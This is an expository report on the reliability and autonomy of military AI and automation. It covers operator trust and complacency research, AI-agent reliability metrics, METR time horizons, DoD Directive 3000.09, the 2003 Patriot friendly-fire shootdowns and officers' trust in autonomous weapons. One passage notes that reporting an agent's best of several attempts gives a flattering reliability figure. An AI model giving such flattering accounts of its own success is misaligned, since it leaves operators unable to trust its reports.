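Human factors researchers use "reliability" more loosely. When they call an aid 75 per cent reliable, they usually mean that it gives the right answer on 75 per cent of trials, which this report calls accuracy. The results below keep the researchers' term, but the percentages apply only to the periods and conditions tested.

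### Two systems that are right 80 per cent of the time

Two hypothetical target recognisers are each right on 80 missions out of 100. One fails at random, and the other fails on all 20 missions in fog and none in clear air. Without a recogniser, an operator is right 70 per cent of the time in any weather.

| Correct results per 100 missions | Fails at random | Fails only in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Operator always uses the system | 80 | 80 |
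| Operator takes over in fog | 78 | 94 |
| System takes three independent looks and the majority wins | 90 | 80 |
| Half the missions are foggy, operator always uses the system | 80 | 50 |
| Half the missions are foggy, operator takes over in fog | 75 | 85 |

Suppose two systems fail equally often, one in fog and the other at random. An operator who knows about the fog problem does much better with the first system, because she can use it in clear conditions and do the job herself in fog. With the second, she can't tell which missions to overrule it on. Rabanser and colleagues similarly point out that an AI agent's accuracy figure doesn't distinguish random failures from predictable ones that occur at the same rate.

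The advantage disappears if she does not know the cause or cannot see it. She can see fog from the cockpit, but not a camouflage pattern that was missing from the training images. If the system fails only on that pattern, its failures will seem random to the crew. They may be worse off than with random failures, because looking again will not help and errors will multiply if the system is deployed to a region where the pattern is common.

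The number of drones also matters. If a commander sends ten drones and needs only one to recognise the target, drones that fail randomly and independently will almost never all fail on the same mission, whereas drones that fail in fog will all fail together on 20 missions in 100. The fog-prone system is better for a single operator who knows to avoid using it in fog and has a good alternative, but it may well be worse for an unsupervised swarm.

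### How small failure rates compound

Suppose a mission takes 50 steps and each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If failures are independent and any one of them ruins the mission, the chance of success is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent. At 95 per cent per step, the chance is about 8 per cent. To complete 99 per cent of missions, the system could fail on no more than about one step in 5,000.

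Failures in the field are seldom independent, which can raise or lower the mission success rate. If a mission has 50 steps and each succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the mission success rate can be anywhere from 50 per cent, if no mission has more than one failure, to 99 per cent, if all the failures fall on the same foggy 1 per cent of missions. Testers therefore have to run whole missions to find the actual rate.

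If the system or its operator repairs half of the failed steps in time, the 60 per cent rises to 78 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 paper from the AI evaluator METR, attributes AI models' growing ability to complete long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. A crew member can also repair a failed step, but must first notice the failure.

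### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, tried to find how unreliable an aid can be before people would do better without it. They drew 35 data points from 20 studies. Each point compared people's performance with an imperfect diagnostic aid to a baseline without one. They then fitted a line relating the gain or loss in performance to the aid's reliability, and the line crossed zero at a reliability of about 0.70. Below that level, people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

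Wickens and Colcombe, who put the reliability threshold at around 0.75, note that people may keep depending on an aid below it even when they would do better to ignore its advice. Workload is a likely reason, because checking the raw data takes attention away from other tasks. A busy operator may accept some of the aid's errors in order to keep flying. Wickens and Dixon found that the aid's reliability affected performance more strongly when workload was high, which fits this explanation. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation by Schuler (2024), describes participants who gave up some accuracy in detecting threats so that they could attend more to a tracking task. That is a sensible trade if the tracking matters enough, but a score for the detection task alone would make it look like misuse.

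The 0.70 crossover that Wickens and Dixon found must partly reflect how hard the tasks were for the people in those 20 studies, so it is not a universal standard. Someone who simply follows an aid will be as accurate as the aid, and so breaks even when the aid is as accurate as they are without help. A sonar operator who is right 95 per cent of the time becomes less accurate by following an aid that is right 85 per cent of the time, while a novice who is right 55 per cent of the time becomes more accurate by following one that is right 65 per cent of the time.

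The 0.70 figure also doesn't account for the kinds of error an aid makes or their consequences. The launcher detector that never alerts would easily exceed it. Because 0.70 is an average across laboratory tasks rather than a property of machines, it would be a poor requirement to write into a procurement contract.

### How people change their checking

A later meta-analysis in Schuler's dissertation examines how people use imperfect aids, whereas Wickens and Dixon examined how well people perform with them. It covers 22 studies from 1996 to 2021 in which participants did two tasks at once. Schuler distinguished following the aid blindly from checking it against other information, and related each behavior to how often the aid was right when it gave an alarm, or when it gave none.

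For every 10-point rise in the share of correct alarms, blind compliance rose by about 7 points and cross-checking fell by about 5. For every 10-point rise in the share of correct silences, blind reliance rose by about 9 points and cross-checking fell by about 9. The lines for following and checking cross where about 70 per cent of alarms, or about 60 per cent of silences, are correct. Schuler calls this the point where operators switch from checking to following, notes that it is close to Wickens and Dixon's threshold, and suggests that operators are checking appropriately.

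The data don't fully support that conclusion. Wickens and Dixon's 0.70 is a share of all outputs, while Schuler's 70 per cent is a share of alarms, and these can differ widely. The launcher detector in the previous section, for example, was right about 95 per cent of vehicles but only 27 per cent of its alarms. The data on cross-checking alarms also come from only three articles, and the data on silences from two.

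An average slope can also hide abrupt choices by individuals. Schuler recounts four experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant. When participants could not check an alarm, most either followed or ignored at least 90 per cent of alarms, and they ignored that many only when half the alarms or fewer were right. Giving participants a way to check made these all-or-nothing strategies much rarer, except with the worst aids. An operator who can look at the raw image may therefore keep using a mediocre recogniser that an operator without the image would switch off.

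People can also react sharply to small changes in reliability. In a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler describes, cutting the share of correct alarms from 90 to 70 per cent reduced blind compliance by roughly 25 per cent. A smaller cut in the share of correct silences, from 98 to 93 per cent, reduced blind reliance by the same amount. Operators who learn that the system sometimes misses things may start watching everything again, even though it misses very little.

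### Complacency

If people check reliable systems less, they will be worse at catching the failures that remain. Researchers call it complacency when an operator monitors automation too little because it has been working well.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) showed in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* that people can miss more of an automated system's failures when its reliability is constant. Participants in a flight simulation steered, managed fuel and monitored an automated system that was supposed to detect and fix engine malfunctions. For some, the system handled a constant 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of the malfunctions. For others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants with varying reliability caught about 82 per cent of the automation's failures, while those with constant reliability caught only about 33 per cent. The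 difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the system, and they caught nearly all the failures whatever its reliability.

So people could see the failures, but they missed them when other work competed for their attention and the automation performed too steadily to give them a reason to look. In one of the constant-reliability groups, the automation failed on almost half of the malfunctions, so a high success rate cannot be the whole explanation. A steady failure rate seems to be enough for people to settle into a routine.

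Watching a reliable system less can be reasonable, because attention is scarce and most checks will find nothing. Suppose two systems each make 10,000 decisions. One fails 1,000 times and its alert operators catch 82 per cent of the failures, leaving 180. The other fails 100 times and its complacent operators catch only 33 per cent, leaving 67, so the more reliable system still causes less harm. But an official who assumed that its operators would also catch 82 per cent would plan for 18 uncaught failures, and the actual number would be nearly four times as high.

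Operators also sometimes rely too little on good aids. Schuler cites a 2021 study by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used aids that were 60 to 96 per cent reliable. The best aids improved performance most, but participants used them less efficiently than the poorer ones, apparently because they preferred to discount any imperfect aid. These participants were making a binary judgement with the aid's advice, while those in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues had to notice that automation had failed while doing other work. Operators are more likely to become complacent when a system runs in the background, and more likely to underuse it when it advises them on a judgement they are already making.

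### Trusting a machine that is consistently wrong

Bonnie Muir studied trust with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could leave a pump on automatic control or run it by hand. She found that operators can learn to trust a machine that is flawed but consistent, because they come to know the error and allow for it, as a gunner does with a rangefinder that always reads 20 metres long. In a 1996 paper, Muir and Neville Moray reported that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even when it did not affect the plant's output. Consistency can win back some trust, but operators still trust the machine less because of the flaw.

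Muir's result is compatible with the 1993 experiment, where constancy made operators worse, because the two machines were constant in different ways. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's automation failed at a constant rate, but participants could not tell which malfunction it would miss next. Muir's flawed machine made the same error each time, so operators could work out what to do about the next reading. Manufacturers usually quote a rate, which helps operators judge how much to expect from the system over an afternoon but not how to handle a particular reading.

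An operator who has learned to compensate for an error can also make mistakes once the error is fixed. If a software update corrects the rangefinder, a gunner who keeps subtracting 20 metres will miss. Engineers who improve a system that people have adapted to have to tell them exactly what changed.

### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

In 2026, Rabanser and colleagues applied these distinctions to AI agents, which use language models and software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding information online and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail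 at random and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

Their score for consistency of outcome averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The recogniser that fails at random has p = 0.8 on every mission and scores 0.36, while the one that fails only in fog scores 1. A system that never works would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

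If each recogniser attempts every mission five times, the random one succeeds at least once on more than 99.9 per cent of missions, but all five times on only 33 per cent. For the fog-prone one, both figures are 80 per cent. A developer who lets an agent try repeatedly and reports the best attempt is publishing the more flattering at-least-once figure, but an operator who gets a single attempt also needs to know how often the agent succeeds every time.

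Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rising capability had brought only small gains in overall reliability. All the models had low outcome consistency, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways of solving a problem. The agents generally handled broken tools and altered data formats well, but several did much worse when instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. In a headquarters, two watch officers could ask the same question about an enemy unit and get different answers.

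The results on predictability were mixed. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, which is whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, had improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones. Without discrimination, an operator can't use even calibrated confidence to decide which output to doubt, as with the detector that scored every vehicle 0.02. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes a case where discrimination would be valuable, in which an unmanned ground vehicle tries to evade a pursuer on a road network and a human supervisor can change its plan. A low-confidence report helps that supervisor only if it comes on the runs that are likely to fail.

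The researchers kept safety out of the overall average, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1 per cent would still have a high average score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also warns that a few failures of AI agents are catastrophic, though most are benign. For systems that act on the outside world or retain memory, it adds recoverability and governability to the four dimensions.

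These measurements have limits for military use. Handling airline refunds is very different from targeting, and each benchmark used only one software set-up for running the agents. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also have successors. The method is more applicable to military systems than the scores are. A force could run its own planning aid five times on the same scenario, reword the order and count how often the recommended plan changed.

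### Why a time horizon is not a reliability figure

METR's time horizons are among the most widely cited measures of AI progress, and they are easy to misread as measures of reliability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating its success to the human times. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

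A 16-hour horizon means that an agent fails half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. It does not mean that the agent can work unsupervised for that long. A commander can use the figure to judge how hard a problem is worth handing over for a first attempt, provided that somebody can check the result.

Requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. For GPT-5, an August 2025 model long since overtaken by newer ones, METR's 50 per cent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post relaying METR's results. Extending a curve of the type METR uses through those two points gives a 99 per cent horizon of about half a minute.

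That last number is unreliable because the curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and those that take 30. Within that range, giving a model shorter tasks may improve its reliability very little.

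Different patterns of success and failure can also produce the 50 per cent rate. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and sometimes succeeded on the rest. It therefore behaved partly like the fog-prone recogniser and partly like the random one. A user who could learn which tasks belong to which third would get far more from it than the average suggests.

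As models become more capable, they also become somewhat more reliable. METR finds similar trends for its 50 and 80 per cent horizons and expects the same at higher success rates, so newer models should fail less often on a task of fixed length. This is compatible with the small gains that Rabanser and colleagues report, because a model can fail less often while its remaining failures are still erratic and hard to predict.

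Success on well-specified tasks also may not carry over to ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, although that is closer to what a crew would want. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Armed forces face the same difficulty in measuring this for their own systems, because rarer failures take more trials to count.

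## Level of autonomy: how much the system does without a human decision

A failure does less harm if someone has a chance to stop it, so the reliability a crew needs depends partly on how much the system does by itself. Level of autonomy is how much of a task, and which stages of it, a system carries out without a human decision. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. People who argue about such weapons often have different machines in mind.

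### Three ways to describe autonomy

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the best-known scale in 1978 for undersea robots that people control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated its ten levels in 2000, roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the human decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
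| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement at all |

If the operator does nothing, for example because they are distracted, a level 5 weapon doesn't fire but a level 6 weapon does.

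A single number poorly describes the autonomy of a system that does several jobs, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone, for example, might point its own camera at movement, label the vehicle there as a missile launcher, recommend a strike and guide the missile. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

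Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines the categories that determine who must approve a weapon for US forces. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement.

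US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons, as well as operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack, provided that they target equipment. The design of a weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a human does not have to approve each shot.

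A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the January 2023 version is presumably still in force.

### One air-defence battery under all three

An air-defense battery might have a radar, a control cabin and missile launchers. Its software tracks objects in the air, classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile, and ranks the threats. In semi-automatic mode it recommends a target, and an operator presses a button to fire. In automatic mode it fires at whatever it has classified as an incoming missile unless the operator stops it.

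| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ten levels | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| Acquiring information | Automated | Automated |
| Analysing it | Automated | Automated |
| Choosing an action | Software recommends, operator decides | Automated, with a veto |
| Carrying it out | Automated after approval | Automated |
| Directive 3000.09 | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon |

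The ten levels describe the mode that the crew has selected, so the battery's level changes when the crew changes mode. The directive classifies the equipment, and it counts a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous even if the crew never uses automatic mode. If the manufacturer removed that mode, the battery would become semi-autonomous, although an operator who only used the other mode would notice no difference.

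Only the four stages show that classification is automated in both modes. At level 5, the operator approves a shot at a symbol on a screen. If the software has labelled a friendly jet as a missile, her approval does little to prevent a mistaken shot unless she can check the label some other way. Under the directive, she would probably still count as having selected the target, just like an operator who had identified the aircraft through binoculars.

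The time available to the operator also matters, and none of the three descriptions includes it. A missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second. If the radar picks it up at 60 kilometres, the operator has at most a minute to veto. If it appears over the horizon at ten kilometres, she has at most ten seconds, so in practice level 6 works like level 7.

The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons, which seem to include most software that recommends targets. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover targeting software such as Maven.

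### Autonomy is not capability or complexity

Autonomy can vary independently of capability and complexity. Capability is what a system can do and how well, and complexity is how many interacting parts or rules produce its behaviour. A sea mine acts alone once a crew has laid it, but it can do very little and its trigger may be simple. A language model that drafts plans for a headquarters may be highly capable and complex, yet have almost no autonomy if an officer approves every step.

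A captain can raise a system's autonomy without changing its capability or complexity. In *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper, Montgomery (2019) imagines a US destroyer whose crew has set its Aegis air-defence system to need permission before firing, as is normal in peacetime. Supersonic missiles arrive with less than five seconds' warning and hit the ship before anyone gives permission. Turning a key would have let the system fire without it. Montgomery argues that policymakers have overestimated both the time available and the superiority of human judgement. The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how often permission would come too late.

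Complexity mostly affects predictability. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that systems built from if-then rules can be reliable in predictable settings but often do badly in new ones. Operators find neural networks' errors harder to foresee. Lowering a system's autonomy gives someone a chance to catch errors but does not make them more predictable, and it helps only if that person has something to check the output against.

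### What more automation does to performance

Automating more of a task should help while the automation works and hurt when it fails, because operators lose touch with a job they no longer do. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, since a taller tree falls harder. A 2014 meta-analysis tested it on 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the task, more stages or a larger share of one stage.

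They ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is +1 if every step up in automation went with a higher result, −1 if every step up went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no pattern.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when the operator takes over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
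| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

The strongest evidence is that more automation improves routine performance. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Workload fell in six experiments but rose sharply in two, so a commander can't assume that a more automated system will relieve a tired crew.

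The trade-off was steepest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. An air-defence system makes this change when it goes from labelling a track as a probable missile to recommending that the crew shoot. In the six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of the situation and so cope better when the automation fails.

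The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the team behind the meta-analysis ran both. The method also records the direction of a significant effect but not its size, so a slight delay in taking over counts as much as a disaster. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts. The general pattern is plausible, but −0.90 is not a measure of danger in a real control cabin.

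*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of those two experiments. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule and dealt with its faults. One group had an aid that diagnosed each fault, another had an aid that also recommended the repair steps, and a third had an aid that carried out the steps once the student approved. A fourth group worked without an aid.

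The aids improved performance, and only the students with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work. This suggests that the problem arises when automation carries out the action, one stage later than in the meta-analysis, where it arises when automation chooses the action. Automation bias appeared at every level of automation. Limiting a system to diagnosis may preserve a crew's skills without making the crew check the diagnosis more carefully.

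### When a recommendation is wrong

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) varied both an aid's reliability and the stage of a military decision it automated. Eighteen participants did a simulated "sensor to shooter" task, quickly matching enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One aid only organised the relevant information. Three others recommended pairings, and the most automated of these gave a single best choice. The aids were right 80 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in another.

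Correct advice made decisions faster, but wrong advice made them less accurate than having no aid. When the aids were right 80 per cent of the time, a wrong recommendation reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. At 60 per cent, both kinds of aid reduced accuracy. Manzey and colleagues note that accuracy fell most when the aid gave one specific recommendation. A fairly reliable aid that gave one clear answer misled participants most when it failed, yet buyers would probably prefer this kind of aid.

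Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for icing in flight. One version identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended a response. Both versions helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the harm was greater with the version that recommended a response. Pilots followed wrong advice even though the aircraft motion they could feel contradicted it.

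A 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, also described by Manzey and colleagues, suggests the opposite. Participants whose aid would act unless they vetoed it spent longer checking its diagnoses than those whose aid only recommended actions. They also coped better when the aid broke down. People may take more care when they know the machine will act without them. However, the veto group also had a fixed interval for the veto and improved a lot with practice, so the higher level of automation may not have been the cause. At most, the result suggests that a veto can keep operators alert if they have enough time to use it.

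### The Patriot friendly-fire cases

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that can either recommend a shot or fire automatically.

On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the way the jet was flying had led the system to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. The battery crew also lacked a full picture of the airspace because their communications equipment had not arrived.

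The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The information they could have used to check the system's classification of the jet either agreed with it or was missing. The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. By this account the crew made the decision to fire, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the mistake.

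On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. When the crew made the launchers ready, they effectively authorised a shot they had not decided to take, and the system fired.

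The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board considered this suitable for heavy missile attacks but not for the war the crews were in, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low error rate was dangerous. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. In practice, two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft.

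John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who studied the cases, placed much of the blame on design and training. He argued that engineers had automated functions without working out what role this left for the operators, and that the Army drilled crews in routines without teaching them to recognise when the software might be wrong.

In Lee and See's terms, the crews' trust lacked specificity. The system's record against real ballistic missiles justified trusting it to hit them, but not to distinguish them from friendly jets. The exemption in the present directive has a similar weakness because it covers weapons intended for use against equipment, even though a battery that mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile can kill people.

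Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The 2023 version already requires realistic tests and displays that clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the system's. Those rules might have helped in April 2003, when readying the launchers had a consequence the crew did not intend. They would have done less for the Tornado, because a clear display would still have shown the wrong label.

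### Does more autonomy lower trust?

Many people expect operators to trust a system less as it becomes more autonomous. Operators who hand over a decision lose the chance to correct it, and they may still have to answer for the result. They may also doubt, as Ramos (2026) does, that software can make such a decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but argues that software lacks the judgement about intent that close ground combat requires.

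Ramos's main example is his own mistake in 2009, when his snipers, machine-gun team and intercepted radio traffic all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised fire, which hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos concedes that software that flagged contradictions might have helped. The episode shows how badly people can err even with many advantages, but it can't show that a machine would have done worse. The Patriot cases also complicate his distinction, because both happened in the sky, where he expects targets to be easy to tell apart.

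In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) tested the expectation in three survey experiments with the US public. Varying control from fully human to fully machine had little effect on respondents' trust in the system's reliability. But as autonomy rose, respondents reported less interpersonal trust and placed less blame on a drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians.

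The expectation seems to be wrong, at least among the public, for trust in a system's performance, which is the kind most military studies measure. It seems right for the kind of trust people place in one another. However, the respondents judged scenarios with nothing at stake, and officers' ratings at different levels of autonomy are a better guide to how operators would react.

The level of autonomy can matter to an operator even if it doesn't change her trust, because it changes the consequences of the system's errors. Suppose a battery marks 1,000 tracks as missiles and 20 of them are friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, it attacks all 20 if nobody intervenes. If an operator instead reviews every track, catches half of the mistakes and wrongly holds fire on 3 per cent of the real missiles, she spares ten friendly aircraft but does not attack about 29 missiles. The review is worthwhile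 only if attacking a friendly aircraft is at least about 2.9 times as bad as failing to attack a missile.

With the nine real and four false missiles of the Patriot illustration, the same operator would spare two friendly aircraft and leave an average of about 0.27 real missiles unchallenged. The operator's review would then be worthwhile unless leaving a missile unchallenged were more than seven times as bad as attacking a friendly aircraft. The right level of autonomy can therefore change from one week of a war to the next, even if the software and the operator's skill stay the same.

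The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous uncrewed jets that will work with human operators, and hopes that trust in them will grow with use. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July that operators would come to trust the jets through simulations and exercises. His view implies that experience can build trust at a given level of autonomy, although Roff and Danks doubt that a good record is enough to justify trusting an autonomous weapon.

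Some people in industry want autonomy to increase as trust grows. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports the views of Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, on countering large groups of drones that leave only seconds to respond. Hiatt wants humans in the loop at first and eventually outside it. He was promoting his company's weapons, so his confidence is not independent evidence that they deserve trust.

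The obstacles to trusting AI agents are partly organisational. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) expects that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions before they are comfortable with agents. A new permission can immediately change how an airman uses an agent, even if the airman's opinion of it stays the same.

### The 2026 dispute over fully autonomous weapons

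In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance in the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

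In a public statement in late February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. But he said frontier models, the most advanced available, were not yet reliable enough to power them, and that using the models this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He also said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

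The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

Neither side publicly claimed that the models available at the time could be trusted to choose and attack targets on their own. They disagreed about who should decide when the models could be. The Pentagon is accountable for military operations and knows far more about them than a supplier does. But a developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, and a use can be lawful even if the model is too unreliable for it.

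The two sides' terms also differed from the directive's. By "fully autonomous" Amodei meant weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. The directive has no such category, and it counts some weapons as autonomous even when an operator is standing by to intervene. A model that ran the imaginary battery in automatic mode would be part of an autonomous weapon under the directive, but it might not fit Amodei's description because the operator could veto its actions. If a contract banned "fully autonomous weapons" without defining them, both parties could believe they had secured the terms they wanted.

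The models Amodei was describing have since been replaced, so his judgement needs new evidence. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in models released as late as mid-2026, but the tasks were office and customer-service work. The directive requires more relevant tests, under realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. Results from such tests, broken down by what the operator could still check and stop, would be much better evidence of whether a frontier model belongs in a weapon than either side's statements were.

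## How service members weigh accuracy, autonomy and consequences

In Zwald and colleagues' experiments, the US public trusted a system's reliability about equally whether a human or a machine controlled it. Military officers seem to care more about who is in control. In Lushenko's experiment (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026), nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated imaginary AI systems. Full autonomy lowered their trust almost as much as a large drop in precision did.

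### How a conjoint experiment works

Officers who are asked which features of a weapon matter to them can answer that all of them do. In a conjoint experiment, officers instead rate whole systems whose features vary at random. The researcher then compares the average rating of systems that had a feature with the average rating of those that lacked it.

Suppose an officer rates her trust in four drones on a scale from 0 to 1.

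| | Human control | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Imprecise | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The precise drones average 0.7 and the imprecise ones 0.6, so precision adds 0.1. The human-controlled drones average 0.75 and the autonomous ones 0.55, so autonomy subtracts 0.2. If she had seen only the precise autonomous drone and the imprecise human-controlled one, precision would have seemed to lower her trust. Features of real weapons often occur together like this, and varying them randomly separates their effects.

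Lushenko varied nine features:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes, protecting troops or collecting intelligence
- precision
- how much control a human kept
- civilian deaths
- soldiers' lives saved
- the contribution to the mission
- regulation (none, US or international)
- which other country had adopted the system

The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used the system against an equally powerful enemy. Each officer rated nine profiles from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), which produced more than 800 ratings. Lushenko converted these to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step on the original scale equals 0.25 and the midpoint is 0.5.

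### What changed the officers' trust

| Change in the system | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | Steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths: from 0–2 to the highest number | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Precision: from moderate to maximum | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Control: from shared between human and machine to fully autonomous | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Regulation: from none to international | +0.09 | +0.36 |
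| Purpose: from strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Contribution to the mission: from medium to high | +0.05 | +0.20 |

Average trust rose from 0.59 at moderate precision to 0.62 at substantial precision and 0.70 at maximum precision. Most of the gain came between substantial and maximum precision, so a contractor who improved a mediocre system to a fairly good one might gain little extra trust.

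The officers' trust averaged 0.68 for systems in which human and machine shared control, compared with 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. They also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control. Full autonomy lowered trust more when the system carried out strikes, and that combination lowered trust by 0.12.

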